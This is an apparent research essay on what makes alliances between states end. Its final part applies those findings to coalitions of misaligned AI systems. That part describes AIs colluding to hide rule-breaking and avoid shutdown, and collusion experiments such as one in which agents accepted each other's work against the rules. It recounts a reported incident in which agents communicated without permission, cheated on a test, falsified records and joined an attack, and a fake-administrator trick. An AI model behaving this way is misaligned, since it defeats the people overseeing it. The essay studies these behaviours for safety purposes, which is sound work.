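Kahn's study models changes in the network of alliances together with the disappearance of groups, and finds that groups with more ties survive longer. Earlier studies had found the same, but they treated each group as independent of its allies. *The Crying Game*, a dissertation on armed groups in civil wars, argues that small local groups ally with powerful partners to avoid annihilation, not because they expect to win.

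If alliances keep armed groups alive, losing an ally may endanger them. But a dying group is also less useful to its partners, who may therefore leave. It is hard to tell from yearly records of who cooperated with whom whether a group's decline or the loss of its allies came first. Researchers could make progress by separating alliances that ended because a group ceased to exist from those that ended while both groups were still active.

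### State sponsors

A foreign government that supports two armed groups could do some of what a court or treaty does for other allies. It can pay for their cooperation, settle their disputes and withdraw support from a group that cheats. According to Blair and colleagues, Bapat and Bond (2012) theorize that groups sometimes seek a sponsor partly to give it this power over relations between the groups.

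Yang (2024), in *The Ties That Bind*, adds that a sponsor can make an alliance's structure more stable and help its members withstand attacks on their organisations. Yang compares Hamas with al Qaeda. Iran sponsors Hamas and has largely organised Hamas's relations with other Palestinian groups, whereas al Qaeda has struggled to keep its network of allies and affiliates together.

The statistical evidence is much less clear than the theory. In Blair and colleagues' Cox model, sharing a sponsor multiplies the hazard of ending a material alliance by 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.88. Their competing-risks model gives 0.72, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.32. The data are compatible with a shared sponsor making alliances considerably more or less durable, or doing neither.

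The average could also combine opposite effects of sharing a sponsor. A sponsor that wants a united front will press its clients to cooperate, but one that fears losing control of them may prefer to keep them apart. If a sponsor cuts its funding, several alliances that depended on it may fail at once. An indicator for having the same sponsor captures none of this, so a better test would record when sponsorship began and ended and whether the sponsor was trying to unite its clients.

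### Killing or capturing a leader

Leaders seem to affect whether armed groups' alliances last, as they do for states at war. *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown* (Blair, Horowitz and Potter 2022) combines data on militant alliances with records of operations against group leaders. It finds that a group's alliances were more likely to end after such an operation removed its leader, particularly if that leader had founded the group.

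Losing a leader may end a group's alliances because the group becomes too disorganised to help its partners, because the partners fear they will be attacked next, or because the new leader wants a different strategy. Losing a founder has a larger effect, which suggests that these alliances depend heavily on personal relationships, though founders may also be more important to the running of a group.

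Governments are more likely to find and kill the leader of a group they have already infiltrated, and the group's allies may leave because of the infiltration rather than because the leader died. Comparing successful operations with attempts that narrowly failed would deal with much of this problem, since the groups targeted in both had attracted the same attention. If alliances ended about as often after the failed attempts, the leader's death was probably not why the allies left.

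## How far the statistical findings can be trusted

Studies of how alliances end largely cover the same two centuries of treaties, and often use the same dataset. If these data are skewed, several studies can agree and still be wrong in the same direction.

### Pairs that never became allies

Researchers can observe endings only among states that chose to ally. Paul Poast's book *Arguing about Alliances* studies the earlier negotiation stage, using a dataset of failed and successful talks. According to a roundtable on the book from ISSF, an international security forum, Poast argues that talks tend to succeed when the parties agree on which countries they would fight and how. If their war plans are incompatible, the talks will probably fail, especially if a country has attractive alternatives. His example of a failure is the 1901 negotiation between Britain and Germany.

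Many pairs of states with poor prospects never sign an alliance and so never enter the data. This hides the effect of anything that discourages states both from signing and from staying. Suppose that half of all pairs have a strong common interest and would break 20% of their alliances within ten years, while the other half would break 40%. Having different kinds of government adds ten percentage points to either figure. If pairs with similar governments always sign, but pairs with different governments sign only when their common interest is strong, 30% of alliances in each group will break. A researcher would conclude that the difference in government has no effect, although it makes every pair more likely to break an alliance.

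By the same reasoning, if democracies ally with each other more readily, their alliances will include more doubtful cases, and the statistics will understate how much democracy helps alliances last. This problem affects changes after the signing less, because governments can't choose partners based on events that haven't happened yet. Selection also doesn't exclude every risky partner. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* starts from the puzzle of why states form alliances even with unreliable partners.

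One remedy is to model the selection as well as the outcome. In a study of crises, Hwang (2025), in *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, built a dataset of 169,916 yearly observations of pairs of states for this purpose, of which only 651 matched a crisis. A similar study of alliances would estimate which pairs sign a treaty and then which treaties end. It would ideally use some factor that affects signing but not ending, which is hard to find. (Selection into treaty terms is a separate problem, since it concerns what the allies wrote and not whether they signed.)

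### Endings that come in clusters

Leeds and Savun adjust their standard errors for the similarity between different years of one alliance, but they treat separate alliances as independent, which often they are not. When the Soviet government abrogated Russia's alliances in 1917, one decision produced several violations. The Soviet Union's treaties with eastern European governments ended within a few years of each other around 1991.

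Alliance endings that come in groups carry less information than independent ones, and a formula from survey research gives a rough idea of how much less. If n endings come in groups of m, and the correlation within a group is r, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent endings. With 180 premature terminations in groups of three and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 90, and the true standard errors are 41% larger than the calculated ones. These values of m and r are invented, but an increase of that size would make two of the effects on premature termination lose significance at the 5% level. The effect of a change in power loses significance if its standard error grows by 36%, and the effect of a change in institutions loses it at 15%. The effect of a new outside alliance would still be significant if its standard error grew by 250%.

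Dependence can distort the estimates themselves as well as their margins of error. Warren (2010) argues in *The geometry of security* that an alliance is a public signal, so it influences what other states expect and do. He modelled alliances as an evolving network and found that shared friends and enemies strongly influenced states' choice of partners. Models that ignore such ties are likely to give biased results. For example, if democracies tend to have many allies in common, and those shared ties hold their alliances together, a model that treats each pair of states separately will overstate the effect of democracy.

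The Cold War blocs are the extreme case of alliances that depend on one another. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Latent Space Approach to Modeling Evolving Communities* (2020) analysed alliances from 1950 to 1979 and found that the blocs drove almost all changes in the network. Treating each Soviet alliance in those years as an independent observation therefore exaggerates how much the data can show.

Governments also copy each other's treaties. *Following the Leader* describes an 1864 pact in which Colombia and Ecuador specified how many naval forces each would provide, as the leading alliance of 1815 had done. Neither country had a functioning navy, and Colombia had abolished its naval ministry almost forty years earlier. A copied clause like this is weak evidence of what the members needed or intended to do. If copying is common, it will usually bias the estimated effects of treaty terms towards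 zero.

### The alliances left out

Leaving out multilateral alliances and those signed after 1989 makes a large difference to the estimated absolute risk. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) calculates from ATOP data that before the Second World War an alliance had an almost one-third chance of disappearing within five years, or roughly 8% a year. After the war the chance was only 5%, or roughly 1% a year. The average rate of premature termination in Leeds and Savun's data falls between the two, at 4% to 5% a year, so applying it to a present-day alliance could overstate the risk several times over.

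Part of the fall probably comes from how network studies count alliances. If they count each pair of allied countries separately, a pact with twelve members counts 66 times, so a few large, durable pacts can dominate the postwar figure. The fall among bilateral alliances may have been smaller.

The change over time can also bias the hazard ratios. None of the ten predictors in Leeds and Savun's main model is the historical period. If treaties with economic provisions were more common after 1945, when alliances lasted longer for other reasons, the estimated effect of those provisions would include some of the period's stability. The same goes for democracy. If joint commands were also mostly a postwar practice, military coordination would instead look less harmful than it is.

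Estimating the model separately for each period would help, but obvious dividing lines such as the Soviet collapse may be the wrong ones. *Detecting Structural Changes in Longitudinal Network Data* (2018) examined alliances among 104 states from 1946 to 2012 and placed the main change between 1978 and 1980, about a decade before the collapse. It attributes the change to détente and the rise of the Non-Aligned Movement, which made the division between the blocs less important. One of its statistical criteria favoured two changes instead of one.

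### Treaties nobody mentions

ATOP's coders keep an open-ended alliance in force if they find no sign that it ended. Some of these alliances may have ended decades ago. Each one that did adds years to the data in which the members' power or institutions had changed but the alliance is recorded as continuing, so the error usually makes such changes look less likely to end an alliance than they are.

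Suppose alliances with a change in power truly end at a rate of 10 per 100 alliance-years and others at 5, a ratio of 2. If forgotten treaties add 50 alliance-years to the first group and none to the second, the first group's measured rate falls to 10 per 150, or 6.7 per 100, and the ratio falls to 1.3.

The early data are probably the worst affected. According to *Following the Leader*, nearly all alliances before the First World War were secret, so governments had no need to announce when one ended.

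Forgotten treaties also raise a technical problem, because no government has a reason to end them formally. Williford (2021), in *Using the Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, points out that standard duration models assume every case will eventually end, and that the results can be biased if some never will. A cure model separately estimates whether a case is at risk of ending and, if it is, how soon it ends. Williford applied one to civil war recurrence and reached different conclusions from those of the standard Cox model. The problem is probably smaller for alliances, since only 27 of Leeds and Savun's 304 cases were still in force at the end of 2001. A simpler check would be to drop each alliance from the data once no government has mentioned it for ten years, and see whether the hazard ratios rise.

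### Whether the models can forecast

A predictor can be statistically significant and still be of little use for forecasting. If a member's power has changed in 600 of 1,000 alliance-years, the earlier illustrative risks of 5.6% a year after a change and 3% otherwise imply about 34 premature terminations in those 600 alliance-years and 12 in the other 400. Predicting a termination whenever power had changed would identify 34 of the 46 terminations, but 94% of those predictions would be wrong. Always predicting survival would be right 95% of the time but would miss all 46 terminations.

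The proper check on these findings is an out-of-sample test, in which researchers estimate a model on some cases and use it to predict others. This test is needed because any model partly fits chance events in its own data, such as two democracies that happened to quarrel, and those events will not recur in new cases.

Researchers often score such predictions with the concordance index. Among all pairs of cases where it is known which ended first, the index is the share in which the model gave that case the higher risk. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose alliance A ended in its fourth year and B in its ninth, while C was still in force after twelve. The model gave A a risk score of 2.9, B 1.0 and C 1.5. It ranked A correctly against both B and C but put C above B, so the index is 2/3, or 0.67. If the data on C had stopped in its sixth year, the pair of B and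 C would not count, because researchers could not tell which ended first.

Leeds and Savun report no test of this kind, and there seems to be no published one for alliance endings. The closest work is by researchers at CNA, an American research organisation. Their Modern War Institute article describes machine-learning models that use nine variables to measure how closely 150 countries are aligned with others. These models don't measure alliance endings, because a country can become less aligned with its ally without ending the treaty.

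ATOP now covers treaties signed up to 2018, so researchers could run the test:

1. Fit the model on data up to 1989 and fix its coefficients.
2. For each later year, calculate the risk for every alliance in force, using only information from the year before. This matters most for new outside alliances, which may be signed after the decision to leave.
3. Calculate the concordance index separately for bilateral alliances and for individual members of multilateral ones.
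4. Compare the result with a model that uses only each treaty's age and expiry date.

The last step shows whether power, threat and politics improve predictions beyond what the treaty's terms provide. Researchers should also check the size of the predicted risks, because the index measures only their order. A model that gave every alliance five times its true risk could still get the top score of 1. Researchers should not split the data at random, because Soviet alliances would then appear in both halves and the model would seem to predict a collapse it had already been fitted to.

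The period after 1989 would be a hard test because it begins with the end of the Soviet bloc and the remaining data may contain few endings. If 200 alliances were in force throughout and 1% ended each year, there would be only about 58.

### What later work has confirmed

Nobody appears to have re-estimated Leeds and Savun's full model on the newer ATOP data. The closest thing to a check on their manuscript is their own published article. Its abstract gives changes in power, changes in institutions and new outside alliances as examples of reasons for breaking a treaty, but does not mention a decline in threat. Since these are only examples, the omission is slight evidence, but it is consistent with the manuscript's weak result for threat.

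The choice of dataset also matters. When Leeds and three colleagues introduced ATOP in 2002, they repeated an earlier study of alliance formation to show how the new data might change past conclusions. Studies of alliance endings by Morrow, Gaubatz and Bennett predate ATOP. Rerunning them with ATOP data would separate disagreements about causes from disagreements about which treaties existed.

Democracy has received the most attention since 2020. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, applied the argument about leaders' supporters to foreign policy more widely. According to Rice University's *New Rice book*, they found that democracies have more consistent foreign policies than other states. This supports the 2009 finding that new leaders do not shorten democratic alliances, though Leeds and Mattes worked on both studies. *Profile least squares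 estimation in networks with covariates* (2024) provides more independent evidence. In its model of the 1995 alliance network, joint democracy, trade and military spending all helped to explain which states were allied, even after allowing for unmeasured groupings. However, which states were allied depends on which alliances had been signed as well as which had ended.

The claim that democracies are more reliable in war has had less support since Nieman and Gibler's 2023 study. Democratic alliances seem less likely to be broken, but it is unclear whether they are more likely to be honoured in war.

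Findings on alliances between major and minor powers also conflict. Hwang cites two earlier studies in which stronger states were more likely to break commitments to their allies, whereas Leeds and Savun found fewer violations in asymmetric alliances. Both findings can be true if minor powers put up with disappointing protectors because they have no alternative. Hwang's own results suggest that major powers restrained their weaker allies mainly during the Cold War, so the effect of asymmetry on how alliances end may also depend on the period.

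### Two alliances under strain

Armenia belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a Russian-led alliance of former Soviet states. When Azerbaijan attacked Armenian territory in September 2022, Armenia asked the CSTO for help, and the alliance sent observers but no troops. Armenia froze its participation in 2024 but was still formally a member at the end of 2025.

Armenia's 1997 mutual-assistance treaty with Russia resembles the alliances in Leeds and Savun's sample, although their model does not cover the CSTO, which is multilateral. Armenia is so small that its share of world capabilities has almost certainly changed by more than 10% since 1997. The 2018 revolution in Armenia and Russia's turn towards autocracy probably count as a change in institutions. Together, the changes in capabilities and institutions would multiply the hazard of premature termination by 2.9.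 The asymmetry between the members would lower the hazard to 1.3 times that of an unchanged alliance between equals. The model would therefore have indicated a moderately raised risk, probably for many years, but it does not explain why the break came after 2022.

The model has no measure of whether an ally kept its last promise, which seems to have mattered most in Armenia's case. Walt listed declining credibility as a cause of alliance collapse, alongside changes in threat and domestic politics. The threat predictor would have been zero, because the threat to Armenia had grown. The model would also not have captured Armenia's search for new partners. In January 2025 Armenia signed a charter on strategic partnership with the United States, which contains no promise of defence. *Strategic partnerships in alliance politics* (2025) introduces a dataset of such agreements, which have spread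 since the 1990s as a more flexible tool than alliances. Adding these agreements to the model would show whether the effect of new outside alliances extends to looser ties.

Little in the statistical findings suggests that NATO is at risk. Russia's invasion of Ukraine increased the threat, and in the study by Leeds and colleagues, a change in a democratic leader's supporters had no effect on early termination. Yet *The Atlantic Alliance* describes serious fear for NATO's durability because of an American president's scepticism. According to Rice University, Leeds suggested that Brexit and some of Trump's first-term policies may be exceptions to a record of democratic consistency, and said the book also considers polarisation and democratic backsliding. A US departure from NATO would count against the finding about democracies, unless American institutions had by then changed enough to alter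 how the country is classified in the model.

Neither case can validate or refute the models. Both alliances were still formally in force at the end of 2025, and both are easy to notice because they are in trouble. A fair test would also have to include alliances without visible trouble that would have looked risky on the same predictors.

### How strong the evidence is for each predictor

The ranking below is a judgement. Disagreement between studies lowers a finding's rank more than having few tests does. The ranking counts only studies of how alliances between states end. The last column shows how much the standard error in Leeds and Savun's manuscript could grow before the result stopped being significant at the 5% level. It uses their model of premature termination for changes after the signing, and their model of violation for the other predictors.

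| Rank and predictor | Tests | Agreement | Robustness to measurement | Room for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Democratic members | 5, with overlapping data | All find longer alliances or fewer violations | Similar results for duration and violation | 52% |
| 2. Change in a member's power | 3 | All appear to find a higher risk | Held at every threshold from 5% to 30% | 36% |
| 3. Asymmetric alliance | 3 | Two of three find a lower risk | Depends on how researchers rank major powers | 83% |
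| 4. New outside alliance | 2, with overlapping data | Both find more renegotiation | Covers formal treaties only; may be preparation for leaving | 253% |
| 5. Military coordination | 2, with overlapping data | Both suggest more broken treaties | Different measures point the same way | 131% |
| 6. Non-military cooperation | 1 | No second direct test | One yes-or-no measure | 94% |
| 7. Change in a leader's supporters | 1 | No second independent test | Requires judgement in nondemocracies | Not tested in the manuscript |
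| 8. Change in institutions | 2 | One finds a higher risk, one finds no effect | Held at thresholds of one to three points | 15% |
| 9. Decline in outside threat | 3 | Mixed | Significant at only one threshold | 36% |

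## Which predictors would carry over to coalitions of AI systems

Several AI systems with different goals could cooperate against human opposition, for example by hiding each other's rule-breaking from the people who supervise them or helping each other avoid a shutdown. Research on alliances between states may offer some clues about what would end such a coalition.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals other than the ones its developers intended, and developers cannot yet rule this out. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (AGIs are AI systems about as capable as people) describes the idea of playing misaligned systems off against each other. If their goals differ from ours, they probably differ from one another's too, so each system might gain more by siding with humans. The essay's title gives the opposing view, that they might ally against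 humans anyway, in which case the idea would work only if people could break up the coalition.

A group of AI systems would be a coalition rather than an alliance, because its members would have no treaty. Wartime coalitions and armed groups are therefore closer comparisons than most of the alliances in ATOP. Most of the differences between AI systems and states arise because AI systems are software, which people can copy, pause and rewrite.

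### A rule for carrying findings over

No dataset of AI coalitions exists, so nobody can estimate their hazard of ending. We cannot use the hazard ratios for states instead, because they are averages over governments with borders, armies and domestic supporters. A finding carries over only if the mechanism behind it would also work among AI systems, and even then only the direction of the effect carries over. For example, the finding that states more often break treaties that require military coordination fails this test, because researchers do not know why it happens.

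The table gives judgements on nine predictors, based on the rule. "Likely" means the mechanism seems to work in much the same way, "conditional" means it works only if something else is true, and "unlikely" means the AI counterpart seems to lack the mechanism.

| Predictor among states | Nearest counterpart among AI systems | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Falling outside threat | People become less able to detect, retrain or shut down the systems | Conditional |
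| Shift in relative power | One system gets an upgrade or more computing power | Likely |
| Better offer from outside | Another AI system or a human group offers more | Conditional |
| New regime or leader | Developers retrain a system or replace it with a new version | Likely |
| Democratic constraint | Members can inspect each other's decision procedures | Unlikely |
| Issue linkage | Members share computing power or information | Conditional |
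| Fixed term | A member has a scheduled retirement date | Unlikely |
| Separate fronts | Members work in different places without relying on each other | Conditional |
| Contagion of departures | One member's defection exposes or alarms the rest | Likely |

Experiments with AI agents help with some of these. An agent here is a language model (a system trained mainly on text) that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most experiments study how cooperation starts or how well it works, and even that research is limited for larger groups. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), which reports 2,400 trials, describes coalition formation as missing from earlier work on language models. The agents' goals usually come from a researcher's instructions and their stakes are points in a game, so their behaviour is weak evidence about systems with goals of their own and much more to lose.

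METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a large real incident in July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. They shared information, divided up work and tried to cheat on the test they were taking, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that activity fell after many of the agents' runs stopped at the same time, for unknown reasons. The incident shows that agents from one developer can start to cooperate without permission, but it reveals little about what would make them stop, since an outside event seems to have ended many of the runs.

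### When human opposition weakens

States accept the burdens of an alliance because they feel threatened. For a coalition of AI systems, the threat would be that people could detect what the systems are doing and then retrain them or shut them down.

A rival team can make language models cooperate more, at least in games. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested agents in repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma under three conditions. In the first, the agents played everyone individually. In the second, they played only members of a rival team, and in the third, they played both teammates and rivals. Phi4, a small model, cooperated 21% of the time in the first condition, 13% in the second and 43% in the third. Qwen3 showed the same pattern less strongly. A third model, Cogito, cooperated most when it played only rivals, perhaps because it understood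 the game less well.

The extra cooperation in the third condition was mostly between teammates, as a common-threat argument would predict. But the agents in that condition also had instructions to maximise their team's score, so they may have cooperated for that reason. The experiment never removed the rival, so it did not test whether cooperation ends when a threat does.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) removed the original reason for cooperating, which was a reward rather than a threat. Two agents each checked a piece of computer code for bugs, then decided whether to accept the other's work. The rules let them accept it only after seeing the complete record of how it was done, but the record was always too long to send, so they were required to reject. Accepting usually earned more points, though, because a correct verdict was worth 10. Once both agents had accepted each other's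 work twice, Cahyono saved their history and continued it under different conditions.

| Condition after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a 10-point penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
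| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of rounds in which both agents accepted. Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion but not to continue it. The penalty only cancelled the 10 points for correctly accepting good work, so a larger one might have had more effect.

These agents gave up nothing by continuing after the reward stopped, whereas a coalition against human opposition would require sacrifices and carry risks. A falling threat should therefore matter only if the members reconsider whether the coalition is still worth those sacrifices and risks. Systems that just repeat what worked before may continue even after the threat falls.

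The timing of a breakup would also differ from that in a defensive alliance. If the coalition aims to escape human control, weaker opposition means it is close to winning, and states almost never leave a winning wartime coalition early. Members with different goals would have more reason to turn on each other after winning, as the Balkan states did in 1913, but by then it might be too late for people to benefit.

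### When one system pulls ahead

A change in a member's power alters what it contributes to an alliance and what it can demand. The same should be true of AI systems, but the changes could come much faster. A state usually takes years to gain 10% on its rivals, while a developer can release a much more capable version of a system within months.

The other members would probably anticipate this. Suppose two systems agree to split their gains equally, but one of them will receive a major upgrade in the spring. After the upgrade it could insist on a larger share, and no promise it makes now would prevent that. Its partner may therefore prefer to leave before the upgrade, while it still has something to bargain with.

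Growing power seems to damage relations between AI players in *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and fight over Europe. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game and rate their relationships on a scale from enemy to ally. For every model except Claude 4 Opus, relations with the other players worsened steeply as it gained territory. However, the game is designed to reward conquest, so a player that grows threatens all the others.

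Unequal ability is less of a problem when all members can profit together. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices in a simulated market. Two equally large models with long time horizons raised prices to 22% above the competitive level. When one model was less than half the size of the other, prices still rose by 21%. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, although the pair took longer to settle on a price.

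The two experiments are compatible if a stable gap in ability matters less than a changing one. States show a similar pattern. They broke alliances between major and minor powers less often, while shifts in power made violations more common. But neither experiment tested this directly by replacing an agent with a more capable version partway through, so the verdict of "likely" is based mainly on the reasoning about bargaining.

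### Offers from outside

A state is freer to leave an alliance if it has another partner to turn to. An AI system's alternative partner could be another system or a group of people. Since people are also the coalition's opponent, an offer of partnership from them would resemble the separate peace that a government at war offers to one of its enemies.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offers of this kind. A schemer is a misaligned system that strategically undermines its developers' safety efforts. The paper focuses on early schemers, which have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, either directly or through a successor that shares their goals. An early schemer could try to help later, more powerful systems, but those systems might have different goals and cannot promise it anything before they exist. People can negotiate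 with it now. For example, they could pay a foundation whose trustees would spend the money on the system's behalf if it revealed the signals that AI systems use to collude.

The system would have to believe the offer. A government making a separate peace can at least sign a public treaty, whereas an AI system cannot enforce a contract in court. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them, and developers have extensive control over what the systems see. A system might reasonably suspect that the offer is another test.

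*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that the people making an offer may lack the authority to keep it. A company cannot commit its government, let alone humanity, to a payment decades from now. The paper suggests giving priority to deals that both sides can complete soon, because these need less trust. It also treats a deal's feasibility as roughly the product of what each side would gain and how credible each side's promises are. If a system values a payment at 100 but sees only a 10% chance of receiving it, the offer is worth about 10 to that system.

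*Why do they collude with each other* doubts that people would credibly offer AI systems a large share of future resources. It also warns that people may eventually be unable to judge which of several very capable systems is misaligned. If one system accused another and the other denied it, people might reward the wrong one.

Experiments give only a rough idea of whom an AI system would have reason to trust. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a conquest game in which players make non-binding agreements. People kept 65% of their agreements and a mixed group of AI agents kept 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best AI player, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 78%, significantly more than people did. The people were university students and staff playing a game, so their conduct is a poor guide to how a company would treat a formal promise.

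Persuasion might also split a coalition without a real offer. In one of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiations to win some of them over. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy had little effect, while lies and sincere apologies worked better. A fake administrator's command succeeded about as often as the best of these methods but improved the other powers' attitudes by more than twice as much. States have no close equivalent of this weakness. The same small model played all of Turkey's opponents, and stronger models may resist such tricks. Each deception would also give AI systems another reason to doubt genuine offers.

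The verdict is conditional because most of the mechanism depends on whether people can make offers that the systems believe.

### Retraining and replacement

New leaders endanger alliances between nondemocracies when they rely on different supporters, whose interests differ from those of the previous leader's supporters. An AI system has no supporters in that sense, but its developer can change its goals by retraining it, or can replace it with a new version. Either change should similarly endanger a coalition if the new goals no longer favour it.

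In this case, though, the coalition's opponent makes the change. A government at war can rarely choose who rules the countries it is fighting, but developers can normally alter their own systems. Retraining may therefore be a more useful way to break up a coalition than anything the research on states suggests.

Replacing one member may not end collusion. Cahyono wiped the memory of one agent in each colluding pair. If the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but its experienced partner still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents started afresh. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model from its partner.

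Wiping both memories ended the collusion in every case, but wiping only part of them usually did not. These agents' cooperation therefore depended on their record of past rounds. A coalition held together by goals its members learned in training would survive such a wipe, and developers would have to retrain the members to break it up.

Records can also exist outside the agents. In the July 2026 incident, METR found that newly started agents read a shared message board and quickly joined the work in progress. Replacing agents one at a time would have achieved little while the replacements could still read the board.

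A new version may keep its predecessor's goals, since developers tend to train successive versions in similar ways. Redwood Research suggests deliberately changing major parts of the training, such as the data, so that misaligned versions are less likely to share goals. The "likely" verdict applies to changes that alter a system's goals or erase the record its cooperation depends on, and a new version number alone should make little difference.

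Sometimes people can also fix the problem that led the systems to collude. When Cahyono let the agents send complete records and deliberately gave one of them faulty work, their partners accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. The agents had apparently learned to get around a rule they could not follow, and they stopped once they could follow it. A coalition based on conflicting goals would not be so easy to fix.

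### Voters and inspectable decision procedures

Democratic membership is the best-supported predictor of whether alliances between states end, but it is one of the least likely to carry over to coalitions of AI systems, because AI systems have no voters to punish them for breaking a promise.

The closest substitute would be a decision procedure that the other members could inspect. Some people expect AI systems, which could read each other's code, to make more reliable promises than governments. This is a serious objection to comparing AI systems with states, because many alliance problems arise when governments cannot be sure what their partners will do.

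*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, an online discussion, questions whether AI systems could coordinate by examining each other's inner workings. One participant compares this to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that researchers only partly know how to interpret. A system could instead run a copy of its partner in various situations to see how the copy behaves, but the copy might recognise the test and behave differently.

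Reading a system's written reasoning is easier and can be informative. O'Neill and colleagues estimated from the agents' private reasoning that the agents sent a deceptive message in 20% of their negotiations. The other players could not see that reasoning. If they had, some of the deception would have failed, but the agents might also have learned to write misleading reasoning. According to METR, some agents in the July 2026 incident falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

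Even perfect inspection would not replace voters, who give democratic governments a reason to stay in their alliances. If an AI system planned to leave a coalition next month, inspection would only reveal the plan to its partners. They might refuse to cooperate from the start, or cooperate only with systems whose procedures rule out leaving. AI coalitions formed under those conditions might break up much less often than the research on states would lead us to expect.

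### Linked benefits and end dates

AI systems could create something like issue linkage by sharing computing power, tools or information.

The tie lasts only while a member can withhold the benefit. One system can stop lending computing power to another, but it cannot take back information the other has already stored. Linkage should therefore discourage departures if members need a continuing supply of something, and have a much weaker effect if they can copy what they need and leave.

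Promises of future help may also be too unreliable to hold a coalition together. When Duffy and colleagues tracked four models in *Diplomacy*, the models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units, but 10% to 49% of their promises not to attack or interfere. States also find it easier to refrain from attacking an ally than to fight for one. The *Diplomacy* figures are approximate because another language model identified the promises and judged whether the players had kept them.

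A treaty's fixed term mainly gives governments an occasion to renegotiate. An AI system's nearest equivalent is the date when its developer will retire it. The coalition's members do not choose that date, and the retirement removes one of them without giving the rest an occasion to revise their agreement.

A retirement date could still lead a system to defect early. In the model used by Keppo and colleagues, two sellers cooperate until one of them cheats, and then never cooperate again. Let C be a seller's profit in each period of cooperation, D the profit from cheating once, and P the profit in each period afterwards. Cooperation then pays if

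δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

where δ is the weight that a seller gives to the next period compared with the present one. If C is 10, D is 16 and P is 4, the seller has to give the next period at least half as much weight. Suppose a system cares equally about every period in which it will be running. If it has a 90% chance of still running next month, it should cooperate, and if the chance is only 40%, it should cheat.

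The pricing experiment fits this reasoning. The researchers told some agents to maximise long-term profit and others to consider only the short term. Two long-term agents raised prices by 22%, a mixed pair raised them by 10%, and two short-term agents barely raised them.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) looked for defection near the end of ten-round games and found that the agents' choices became more alike in the later rounds. But three agents that all defect also count as being in perfect agreement, so the measure doesn't show whether cooperation lasted.

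The July 2026 incident suggests that agents can also become more cooperative near their end. According to METR, some agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but help the group. An agent near its end has less to lose, so it may be more willing to make sacrifices if it values what the others will do later. A retirement date should encourage defection only if the system's goals concern its own remaining time.

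### Separate fronts and chains of departures

States that fight on a separate front leave wartime coalitions more often, probably because leaving is safer for them. A comparable AI system would work in one company and not rely on coalition members in other companies.

A system that works separately from its partners could probably leave a coalition more easily than one involved in a joint operation, because it could stop helping and its partners might not notice for some time. But people trying to break up the coalition would want information at least as much as they would want one system to stop helping. They would have more reason to make an offer to a system in a joint operation, because it knows more about the others. Whether separate members leave first therefore depends on whether members mostly leave on their own or in response to offers.

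If one AI system left a coalition, others could easily follow. Its departure would weaken the remaining members, as in a wartime coalition. The system that left could also give people evidence against all the others at once, so each of them would have a reason to make a deal before its own information became worthless.

Some AI agents also become more suspicious of everyone after one teammate fails. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen (2026) studied teams of four agents that had to find a shared password to escape a room. Three ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it gave a wrong answer. Agents could spend a coin to check one part of the password, so the number of checks measured distrust.

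After the scripted agent failed once, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at that agent's part, compared with 7% when it had no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the whole team rather than singling out the agent that had failed. A coalition of agents that respond as the Claude models did should be more prone to contagion, because one agent's failure leads them to treat partners that have not failed as less reliable.

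Two failures in a row also had a larger effect than two failures far apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable agent after consecutive failures, compared with 24% when the failures were spread out. The failures were wrong answers, not betrayals, and the agents could not leave the team, so Chen's results concern only the loss of trust that might come before a departure.

Larger coalitions have more members who could leave first. In the pricing experiment by Keppo and colleagues, a group of three long-term agents raised prices by 36%, a group of four by 11% and a group of five by 3%. If the same holds for other kinds of cooperation, a coalition of many systems with different goals would be hard to sustain.

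Several systems might also leave a coalition at the same time without influencing each other. If they all run on the same model, one update could change all of them on the same day, and someone who saw only the dates could mistake their departures for contagion.

### Copies of the same model

All of this assumes that the members are separate parties. Thousands of agents may be copies of one model, and if they all pursue the same goal, they are more like soldiers in one army than allied states. They would have no conflicting interests that could lead them to split after an upgrade or an outside offer.

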